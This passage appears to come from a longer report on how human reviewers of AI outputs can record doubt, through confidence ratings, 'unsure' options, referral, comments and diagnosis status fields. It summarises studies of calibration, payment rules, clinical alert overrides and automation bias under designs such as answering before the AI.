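An employer can let reviewers record doubt with a confidence scale, an "unsure" button, a comment box, or the option to pass a case to a colleague. The best reason to ask about doubt is that the answers can help the employer decide which cases to recheck, what to repair in the system and which decisions to trust as training data.

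| Way to record doubt | What it captures | What it costs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating beside the decision | How strong the doubt is | A few seconds on every case | Reviewers rate every case alike or repeat the AI's confidence |
| "Unsure" choice | That the reviewer can't decide | One click, but somebody still has to decide | Reviewers use it to avoid work, or nobody follows it up |
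| Referral | Doubt strong enough to justify another look | A second person's time, and delay | The second person approves without checking |
| Free-text comment | The reason for the doubt | Time to write it and time to read it | Reviewers type nonsense, or nobody reads what they wrote |

### Confidence ratings and calibration

A reviewer who approves an output and adds "70% sure" gives the employer much more information than the click alone. The number's value depends partly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the person is right. To check calibration, an employer could give a reviewer 100 cases with known answers and sort the decisions by stated confidence.

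| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

This reviewer is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident at 80% and 95%. Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of decisions in each row. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 10.5 points.

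A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the ratings are useful. The reviewer was right in 73 of 100 cases. If they had written "73%" beside every decision, their calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the ratings to find the 27 mistakes. The overconfident ratings in the table are more helpful, because the decisions marked 60% are wrong twice as often as those marked 95%. The employer can recheck the decisions marked 60% first, and can treat this reviewer's "95%" as 80% from now on.

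Entering 1,000 ratings at five seconds each takes almost an hour and a half. A reviewer in a hurry may give every item the same number, especially if the slider is already set to 80% when the page opens. A rating also doesn't include a reason, so the people who maintain the system learn that something may be wrong but not what to look for.

### Confidence moves towards the AI's

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 Americans to guess from details such as age, occupation and education whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time on a scale from 51% to 100%. The AI was right in 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was also about 80%. On their own, participants were right about 64% of the time.

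In one version of the experiment, 90 participants answered a question and rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer and rating. The typical gap between a participant's average confidence and the AI's average was 7.9 points for the first ratings and 3.0 points for the final ones.

Some of this movement is reasonable, since people should become more confident when a fairly accurate system agrees with them. But a rating given after the reviewer sees the AI's output doesn't show what the reviewer thought independently. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that a scan is clear, sees that the AI is 80% sure, and then enters 80%. The log has 80% for both and omits the reviewer's original 60%. To record that doubt, the employer has to ask for the rating before showing the AI's output.

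A rating given before seeing the AI's answer is still not completely independent of the AI. In the cases with the AI, participants always rated first and saw its answer afterwards, yet even these first ratings were closer to the AI's average than the ratings they had given when working alone. Some participants who had started above that average lowered their ratings, and some who had started below it raised them. The change partly persisted in the last 40 cases, which participants rated without the AI.

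The drift made most people's confidence ratings less accurate. During the cases with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their real accuracy. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. Li and colleagues found no reliable correlation after participants began working with the AI.

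Every participant worked with the AI, so practice may explain part of the change. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right weakened the drift. A workplace can rarely do this for real cases, because the answer arrives months later or never, but it could do so for test cases mixed in with the real ones.

### Referral as a third option

In the earlier cost example, accepting a wrong output lost the organisation 10 units and overriding a right one lost it 4. Now suppose the reviewer can also refer the case at a cost of 1, which covers the second person's time and the delay, and that the second person always finds the right answer. If p is the chance that the output is wrong, the expected costs are:

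- 10p for accepting;
- 1 for referring;
- 4(1 − p) for overriding.

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when 10p is below 1, which means p is below 0.1. Overriding has the lowest expected loss when 4(1 − p) is below 1, which means p is above 0.75. Between those limits, the reviewer should refer.

| Chance that the output is wrong | Accept | Refer | Override | Cheapest choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
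| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 3.8 | Accept |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1 | 3.2 | Refer |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1 | 2.4 | Refer |
| 80% | 8.0 | 1 | 0.8 | Override |

With only two buttons, the reviewer should accept any output whose chance of being wrong is below about 29%. Someone with 20% doubt would therefore click "accept", and the log would show agreement. With a third button for referring cases, the same person would refer the output instead. For 100 such outputs, about 20 of them wrong, accepting them all would lead to a loss of 200 units, compared with 100 for referring them.

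Referral can also replace overrides that the reviewer should have made. If each override still takes 3 units of the reviewer's own effort, its total burden on them is at least 3, so a reviewer who wants to minimize their burden will refer even an output they know is wrong. An employer that makes overriding laborious and referring easy may therefore see few overrides and a long queue of referrals.

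### When the second reviewer has no time

Suppose the second reviewer is so busy that they approve everything in the queue. The 100 doubtful outputs now lead to a loss of 300 units, 200 from the 20 errors and 100 from the referrals. The organisation would have done better if the first reviewer had accepted them all. Yet the log looks more reassuring than before, because it shows two people handled each case.

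The second reviewer may check some cases properly and approve the rest without checking. If they check a share q of the referrals, the expected cost of referring is 1 + 10p(1 − q), because errors in the unchecked cases still get through.

| Share of referrals properly checked | Accept up to a p of | Refer between | Override above |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.13 and 0.46 | 0.46 |
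| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Under 35% | 0.29 | Never | 0.29 |

If the second reviewer checks fewer than about 35% of the cases, referral is never the best choice, and the first reviewer is left with two options. The first reviewer can't know whether this is so without learning what happens to the cases they refer. An employer could find out by putting some known errors in the queue and counting how many the second reviewer catches.

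Confidence ratings can help when there isn't time to recheck every doubted output. The hypothetical reviewer who handled 1,000 outputs approved 150 that they doubted, and 30 of those were wrong. At five minutes each, a colleague would need 12 and a half hours to recheck all 150. A colleague with only two hours could recheck 24, and would find about five errors if they chose at random. If the first reviewer had rated how strongly they doubted each output, and their stronger doubts were more often right, the colleague could find more errors by starting with the strongest doubts.

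If an "unsure" button doesn't refer the case to anyone, it is unclear what happens to the output. If the output takes effect after a day unless somebody objects, pressing the button only delays acceptance. The employer has to decide who receives these cases, how soon they must answer, and whether the output can take effect before they do.

A form may let people postpone a decision but record the postponement as a rejection. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which appeared 1,243 times. Clinicians chose "Remind me next visit" 14.6% of the time, and the system counted another 59.6% of responses as overrides. But in almost nine out of ten of those overrides, clinicians explained that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

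Those reasons suggest that clinicians were postponing the alert's advice more than rejecting it, but a manager who saw only the override rate would think they had rejected most of it. The reasons are still only intentions, and some clinicians may have picked one just to close the window. In 18 of the 182 cases where clinicians asked for a reminder, they had done so more than once. Some clinicians used the free-text comments to pass responsibility to another physician, which is a referral only if that physician receives the message.

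### Does "unsure" attract people who want to avoid work?

If "unsure" is always available, a tired reviewer with 50 cases left can mark them all "unsure" without examining them. Survey researchers have long had a similar worry about "don't know" and "no opinion". Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. The option attracted people with the least education most strongly. It also attracted people who answered secretly, perhaps because privacy makes it easier to avoid effort or to admit ignorance.

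Krosnick and colleagues concluded that a "no opinion" option discourages some people from working out opinions they do have, so a survey loses answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations now leave it out. By the same reasoning, reviewers might press an "unsure" button on cases they could have settled with another minute's work.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 American adults online whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everybody could skip any question, but only a random half saw a "don't know" option. People without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. Those with it said "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. Letting people skip questions therefore recorded almost no doubt. An office that tells reviewers they can always ask a supervisor, but shows them only "approve" and "reject", may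 get a similar result.

The effect was largest on the estate tax, where 38.5% of people offered a "don't know" option chose it. A majority seemed to favour abolishing the tax when the option was absent, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was available. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated some questions and removed the option for people who had previously had it. One participant complained, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing".

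People who were offered "don't know" but still gave an opinion were surer of it than people who weren't offered that option. The difference was largest for the estate tax, as we would expect if people who were really unsure had chosen "don't know". But on most questions, the option barely changed the balance between support and opposition among those who gave an opinion. A pollster who wants only that balance can often leave out "don't know", but an employer needs it to find out which outputs to recheck.

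Both explanations are probably right for some people. An employer can distinguish them better than a pollster can because many AI outputs, unlike most political opinions, have a correct answer. The employer could mix easy and difficult test cases into the work. A reviewer who chooses "unsure" equally often for both is probably avoiding effort, whereas one who saves it for the difficult cases is giving useful information.

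With AI, the greater risk may be that people choose "unsure" too rarely. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who saw the AI's advice almost never declined to answer a question, although they always had that option.

### Putting a price on "I'm not sure"

One way to discourage needless doubt without forbidding it is to reward "unsure" less than a right answer but more than a wrong one. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, devised a payment scheme for online data labellers on this principle. The employer secretly includes a few questions with known answers and pays based on the worker's responses to them.

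Their example has three such questions and a reward that starts at 10 cents. Each right answer doubles the reward, each "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who gets all three right earns 80 cents.

Suppose the reward has reached 40 cents and the worker is 60% sure of the next answer. Answering gives them a 60% chance of 80 cents, worth 48 cents on average, so they should answer. If they are only 40% sure, answering is worth 32 cents on average, and they should keep the 40 cents. Under this rule, answering raises the worker's average reward only when they are more than 50% sure.

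The employer can choose a different threshold, T, by multiplying the reward by 1/T for each right answer. In the cost example, a reviewer should accept an output only if they are at least 90% sure it is right, so T would be 0.9. Each right answer would then raise the reward by about 11%, while a wrong one would still reduce it to zero.

The rule also gives little to people who make no effort. If each question has two possible answers, someone who guesses all three has a one-in-eight chance of earning 80 cents, so they earn 10 cents on average. Someone who skips all three also earns 10 cents. If the employer instead paid a third of the 80 cents for each right answer and half as much for each skip, both people would average 40 cents.

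Shah and Zhou prove that any payment rule that makes honesty a worker's best strategy must pay something to a worker who skips every question. If skipping everything earned nothing extra, a worker who was unsure of every question would do better to guess, since a guess might earn something. Similarly, an office that gives reviewers credit for completed cases but none for justified referrals gives an unsure reviewer a reason to guess.

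The researchers tested the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 35 workers for each version of each task. Workers who could say "I'm not sure" made far fewer errors in the questions they answered than workers on ordinary pay, who had no such option. Total pay was similar or lower. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks, the final labels usually had fewer errors, often by half or more, even though each worker had answered fewer questions.

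The experiments introduced the button and the payment rule together, so they can't show how much the payment rule itself contributed. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that people fully understand an unfamiliar rule during a short job worth a few dollars at most.

A hospital is unlikely to pay nurses on a double-or-nothing basis, but it could use a similar score in training. The rule also works as intended only if people want the highest average reward and know how sure they are. Someone who dreads losing everything will skip too often. And if an AI has made a reviewer confident in a wrong answer, the rule will encourage them to give that answer, because it rewards acting on confidence even when the confidence is unjustified.

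### What angry comments revealed

Clinicians at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, could type a comment when they overrode an alert. The group kept these comments for audits, but nobody used them to maintain the alerts. Then a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed how annoyed some clinicians sounded in their comments.

Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, examined rule-based alerts shown between May 2015 and March 2017. The 120 rules with at least ten comments each had received 36,369 in all. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each rule and compared the complaints with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second reviewer checked the conclusions.

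| Result | Rules |
|---|---:|
| Broken: at least one alert appeared when the rule said it shouldn't | 62 |
| Worked as written, but ignored important information in the record | 13 |
| No fault found | 45 |

The 75 rules with problems made up more than a quarter of all rules that had produced an alert. The comments often pointed to the cause. One alert warned that a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A clinician objected, "no potassium on file, but there was a K done!" (K is potassium). The alert appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, for example "hemolyzed", which means that blood cells in the sample had burst. After the hospital fixed the rule, these alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

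Another alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking carvedilol, which is one. The rule missed carvedilol because the drug database listed it in a different class. A third alert recommended monitoring blood levels of cyclosporine in patients who used it only as eye drops.

How often clinicians commented on a rule was a poor guide to whether it was faulty. Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules in three ways and counted how many of the top 20 had problems. A random order would put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20. Ranking by the share of alerts with a comment put only 8 there, while ranking by words and punctuation that suggested irritation put 16 there, and a simple machine-learning classifier put 17. A hospital that counts comments without reading them can therefore misjudge which rules need fixing.

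The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital decided staff could read them all. It began sending the team that maintains the alerts a daily email of the previous day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted. A doctor who types "you are stupid" at a computer probably doesn't expect a colleague to read it. If clinicians learn that colleagues do read the comments, they may write more useful complaints, or they may be too embarrassed to complain.

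Comment boxes can also yield almost no useful information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of them, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". For another 37.7% of overrides, they selected no reason. The menu reason they chose most often was "physician approved override", which records who allowed the override but not why.

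Finding out why override numbers have changed may require asking the staff. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert about isolating infectious patients. Technical staff found no error in the alert and no recent change to it. The team then interviewed people at the site with the most overrides and learned that their work had changed at about that time, when the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19.

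### Reading thousands of comments

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, clinicians left 85,886 comments on alerts in a year. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had two physicians and GPT-4 separately summarise the comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing their source. They rated GPT-4's as more complete, at 3.4 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the physicians', and about equally clear and accurate. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the effort of reading comments is probably a weaker excuse for ignoring them than it was.

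A summary of the most common reasons could still miss the most valuable comment. If 200 clinicians write "patient declined" and one writes that the alert has misread a laboratory result, only that one comment exposes a fault. An employer that uses AI to read comments should ask it for unusual complaints as well as common ones, and keep the original comments.

In *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025) analysed comments on an AI-driven alert at Stanford Hospital. When a patient had a high risk score for deterioration, the alert prompted doctors and nurses to meet and record their assessment. They could tick boxes or write under "Other". The researchers discarded 153 of the 778 written entries as uninformative. GPT-5 later chose the same category as a human coder for about 82% of the usable comments.

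GPT-5's agreement with the human coder depended on how the researchers gave it the comments. When they uploaded a spreadsheet instead of pasting in the text, it often just matched keywords, and agreement fell sharply. A hospital could easily make the same mistake without noticing, so somebody should check a sample by hand.

Comments can also expose errors in AI-written text. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians wrote feedback on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. Their feedback included 46 reports of omissions and 5 of invented content. A low rating could not have shown which problem a summary had. But the physicians could report only what they noticed, and to notice an omission they had to know what else was in the record.

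A comment about a trained model is also harder to act on than one about a fixed rule. Once somebody at Partners understood the carvedilol complaint, they could add the missing drug class. A similar complaint about an AI system might identify the mistake without showing how to change the model, although the developer could still use it as a test case.

### Keeping the doubt in its own field

In the earlier example of "probable pneumonia", the doctor's doubt disappeared when a hospital coder translated the diagnosis into a billing code. A record can avoid this by keeping the diagnosis and the doubt in separate fields. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard for exchanging health records from the health data standards body HL7, has a separate field for the diagnosis's verification status, with six possible values.

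| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | There is not enough evidence to say that the patient has the condition |
| Provisional | A tentative diagnosis, still under consideration |
| Differential | One of several possible diagnoses that guide further tests and early treatment |
| Confirmed | There is enough evidence to say that the patient has the condition |
| Refuted | Later evidence has ruled the condition out |
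| Entered in error | Somebody entered the statement by mistake |

A doctor who accepts an AI's draft diagnosis of pneumonia but is not yet convinced can record it with the status "provisional". A researcher can then count only confirmed cases, and a developer can leave the provisional ones out of a training set. When the test results arrive, the doctor can change the status without deleting the original diagnosis.

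The field can also separate different kinds of override. If an AI drafts "pneumonia" and an X-ray later rules it out, the right status is "refuted", though the draft may have been reasonable on the evidence available at the time. If the software put another patient's diagnosis in the record, the right status is "entered in error", and someone should repair the fault that caused it.

A doctor who is 55% sure of a diagnosis and one who is 90% sure may both choose "provisional", and the status doesn't give the reason for their doubt. The field also describes only the diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether the doctor distrusted the AI or needed another test.

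Doubt can still disappear when one system sends the record to another. An HL7 guide for sharing information about physical activity allows only "confirmed", "refuted" and "entered in error", and explicitly excludes the three uncertain values. A clinic with a provisional diagnosis must therefore leave it out or give it a false status. An exercise adviser may have little use for most tentative diagnoses, but a suspected heart condition could matter a great deal to somebody about to start training.

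### Training labels that keep the uncertainty

Developers usually reduce people's judgements of each example to one answer. Suppose ten people look at a blurred object in an exam video, and seven think it is a hearing aid while three think it is an earbud. A majority vote would label it "hearing aid", just as if all ten had agreed. A soft label records the split as 70% hearing aid and 30% earbud.

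The difference affects what the model learns. During training, each prediction receives a penalty, commonly the cross-entropy, which multiplies each possible answer's share in the label by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer, then adds the results.

| Model's probability of "hearing aid" | Penalty with the majority label | Penalty with the soft label |
|---:|---:|---:|
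| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Training on the majority label pushes the model towards near certainty about an image that people disagreed about. With the soft label, the penalty is lowest when the model gives 70%, so the model is more likely to show low confidence on similar images. The software can then send those images to a person.

Soft labels usually require several people to look at each example, which multiplies the work. It takes less work to ask one reviewer for a confidence rating and use that as the label. Shah and Zhou also tested a version of their payment rule with several confidence levels, such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", and found that the answers workers marked with more confidence were more often right.

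A developer could also discard the doubtful examples. For the invented reviewer, dropping the 150 doubted outputs would cut the error rate from 6% to about 3.5%, but it would also remove 120 right answers, probably on the difficult cases most useful for training the next model. Sending the 150 to a second reviewer would take more work but could keep those right answers.

A single reviewer's rating is only as reliable as their calibration. If the overconfident reviewer in the first example writes 95% when they are right 80% of the time, a model trained on that label will learn to be overconfident, unless the developer corrects the label using test cases. If the reviewer saw the AI's confidence before giving the rating, the label may partly repeat it, and the developer would then be training the new model on the old one's confidence while believing it to be human judgement.

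## Which designs make reviewers check before they agree?

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing the AI's can keep their confidence ratings from echoing it. Researchers expected that it would also make reviewers more likely to notice when the AI was wrong, because they would already have worked out an answer. This judge-first design is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people to make them think at the moment of decision. In medicine, examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

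### Answering before the AI does

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported an early result in favour of cognitive forcing. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each one, participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and so suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

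Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
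| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those who saw the suggestion at once, but still much less often than people with no AI. Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all the meals. The AI was right on three-quarters of them, and the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals it got right from roughly 72% to 67%. These percentages are calculated from rounded figures, but they suggest that participants became more willing to reject good suggestions as well as bad ones.

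Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment supports forcing in general but gives no reason to prefer making reviewers answer first over making them wait 30 seconds.

Participants who enjoyed demanding mental work seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised their success on the whole task, including the choice of replacement, from 2% to 11%. The others' success rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An employer who chose a review screen based on staff preference might well pick the one that let the most errors through.

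### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a trial of a judge-first design with 48 people they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

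In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations. Nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the fourth. In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign that something was broken.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

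Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants must have accepted 42% of them. The judge-first group did worse in that block, accepting 48% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 35% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The judge-first group's initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so their hearing hadn't declined. They abandoned their right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. When the researchers later asked for comments, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three from each group, mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the drop in reliability.

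The trial doesn't support the judge-first design, but it is only weak evidence that the design does harm. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 12.5-point gap in the last block has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 points, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The gap could therefore be due to chance, even though the pattern across all four blocks was statistically significant.

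### Why the results differ

The comparison groups in the two experiments had different amounts of work to do. In the meal experiment, participants who saw a suggestion immediately could copy it without studying the photograph. In the heart-sound trial, everyone had to play the recording and classify it, even those who had already seen the AI's answer. Asking participants to answer before seeing the AI's answer may therefore have added little effort.

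Errors about meals were also easier to confirm. Someone who notices bread in the photograph can see that it is missing from the AI's list, while someone who thinks they hear a heart murmur has no similar evidence to confirm it. The participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts 3 out of 5 on average, and almost half had no professional experience.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants came to doubt themselves more than the AI. As the system got worse, the judge-first group's confidence in their initial answers fell faster than trust in the AI, although those answers were about as accurate as before. A participant who has been told that a system is 96% accurate, and keeps disagreeing with it, may reasonably conclude that they have misheard. If so, judging first does not give people the confidence to keep their answer when the AI disagrees.

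The last block may have been a special case. Before the judge-first group saw any recommendation, they had to make sense of a sound and a picture that didn't match, and they may have been glad of the help. The trial can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of an AI that was always wrong.

Neither study varied these conditions, so the explanations remain tentative. But in both studies, when the AI was wrong, people did worse with it than without it, even under forcing designs. So if a hospital has radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result because jurors then blame them less, it may gain some legal protection without catching more errors.

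### What first answers are still good for

Even if reviewers defer to the AI, the employer can tell from their first answers that something has changed. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no, a reviewer working alone is right 75% of the time, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong.

| AI's accuracy | First answers that match the AI's |
|---:|---:|
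| 90% | 70% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 25% |

If the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, its agreement with the reviewer's first answers would fall from 70% to 55%. The employer could see this even if the reviewer then changed every answer to match the AI's and noticed nothing wrong. The employer couldn't tell the cause from the drop alone, since the cases might have become harder or the reviewer more tired, but the drop would be a good reason to investigate.

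The employer could ask for a first answer on a random 100 of 1,000 cases, which would probably reveal a drop of this size with a tenth of the extra work. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients, may be better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

### Requiring evidence that the reviewer can see

An employer can also specify what a reviewer must find before agreeing. Duolingo tested such a rule on the proctors of its English exam, who had upheld half of the fake cheating alerts in their normal work. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) planted these alerts in two studies, reported in *When Machines Mislead*. The alerts were for "copy-typing", which means copying text from another source instead of composing it. A real detector checks the rhythm of a candidate's keystrokes for this.

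For each study, the researchers randomly chose 170 exam sessions in which neither the detector nor the proctors had found a problem, and added a fake alert to each. The candidates already had their certified scores, so nobody lost a result. The proctors did not know that any alerts were fake.

In the first study, in early 2025, Duolingo's guidelines listed irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements as signs for proctors to look for in the video. In March, Duolingo removed irregular typing from the list and added the presence of an external resource, such as notes. It also told proctors not to uphold an alert if they observed no suspicious behaviour. The second study took place in July.

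| Alerts that proctors rejected | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fake | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine | 9% | 13% |

Removing irregular typing may have mattered as much as adding the new rule. The alert was based on typing, so a proctor who upheld it because the typing looked odd was partly counting the same evidence twice. Under the new guidelines, proctors had to look for something the detector had not measured. Duolingo made both changes together, so the studies can't separate their effects.

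At the threshold used in the experiment, the detector wrongly flags about 1% of people who are not copying. If 10,000 such people took the exam, it would flag about 100. If proctors treated these alerts as they treated the fake ones, they would uphold about 50 under the old guidelines and 29 under the new ones.

### Did the proctors let more cheats through?

A "genuine" alert is one the detector really raised, whether or not the candidate had cheated. Belzak and colleagues describe the rise in rejected genuine alerts as a trade-off, in which protecting honest candidates meant dismissing more valid alerts. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many of the candidates flagged by those alerts had cheated.

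The results are consistent with the new guidelines stopping more false accusations and letting no extra cheats through. Suppose 18% of the genuine alerts were false alarms, and proctors rejected these as often as the fakes but never dismissed an alert about a real cheat. They would then have rejected 9% of genuine alerts under the old guidelines (half of 18%) and about 13% under the new ones (71% of 18%), which match the observed figures. But if almost all the genuine alerts were correct, the same figures would mean that about four more cheats in every 100 escaped.

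Duolingo could find out which is closer to the truth by asking volunteers to copy text during a practice exam and planting those sessions too. The fake alerts may also have been easier to reject than real false alarms, because the researchers attached them to sessions that the detector had scored as very unlikely to involve copying. A real false alarm comes from someone whose typing resembles copying and who may look more suspicious on video.

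### Who benefited from the new guidelines

The proctors' treatment of fake alerts differed sharply by the candidate's nationality.

| Candidates | Fake alerts rejected, old guidelines | Fake alerts rejected, new guidelines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Western (American, Canadian or French) | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% |
| Indian | 40% | 58% |

Under the old guidelines, proctors upheld 82% of the fake alerts about Chinese candidates, compared with 32% of those about Western candidates. After the change, the gap between these groups was no longer statistically significant. The gap between Western and Indian candidates stayed at almost 30 percentage points.

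Only the improvement for Chinese candidates was statistically significant. The paper's discussion also calls the increase for Western candidates significant, but its test does not support this (p = 0.104). The groups were small, with 15 to 30 candidates each. Belzak and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect a mismatch between candidates and proctors, 70% of whom came from the Americas or Europe. An employer that looks only at the overall rate of missed errors could overlook such differences between groups.

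A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the new guidelines caused the improvement. The two studies used different sessions, five months apart, and the exam's design had changed in between. Proctors may have gained experience or received other advice. The mix of candidates also changed, with fewer Chinese and more Western candidates in the second study. If the rejection rate for each nationality had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the combined rate for the three groups by about 6 points, far less than the actual rise of about 33 points.

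The test would have been stronger if a random half of the proctors had received the new guidelines in July while the others kept the old ones.

### Warnings

A warning takes almost no time, which makes it attractive to employers, but the evidence that warnings help is uneven. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people were asked to imagine that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Participants judged whether each of 60 tissue samples had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI was wrong on ten of these samples, all with the same proportions of dark and light cells, and right on the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

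In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. When the AI was wrong, students told "20% wrong" followed it 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. The difference between "20% wrong" and no information was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" could be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that the wording matters.

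The second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Participants who read it followed the wrong recommendations about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who did not. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the experiment with 243 people, the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on.

| Third experiment | Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | Errors on similar samples after it was switched off |
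|---|---:|---:|
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people after the AI was removed, because those who had read it no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and comparing those two groups is the more direct test of the warning.

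More than 80% of the participants who had used the AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true rate of 17%. Yet they followed about a third of its wrong recommendations. They could not identify these from the error rate alone, but in this task they could have done so by looking at the cells.

### Traffic lights for each case

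A warning about a particular case gives the reviewer more to act on. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after faulty recommendations lowered physicians' diagnostic scores by 14 points in their earlier trial. They asked 72 physicians to assess six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The trial's registration required participants to have at least ten hours of training in using such a model.

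Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned some physicians to see ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of judgements by three other AI models from different families. They report that these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

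That is a substantial improvement for something that takes seconds to read. But the score combines cases where the recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show how many more errors the physicians caught or whether they rejected more good advice. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights.

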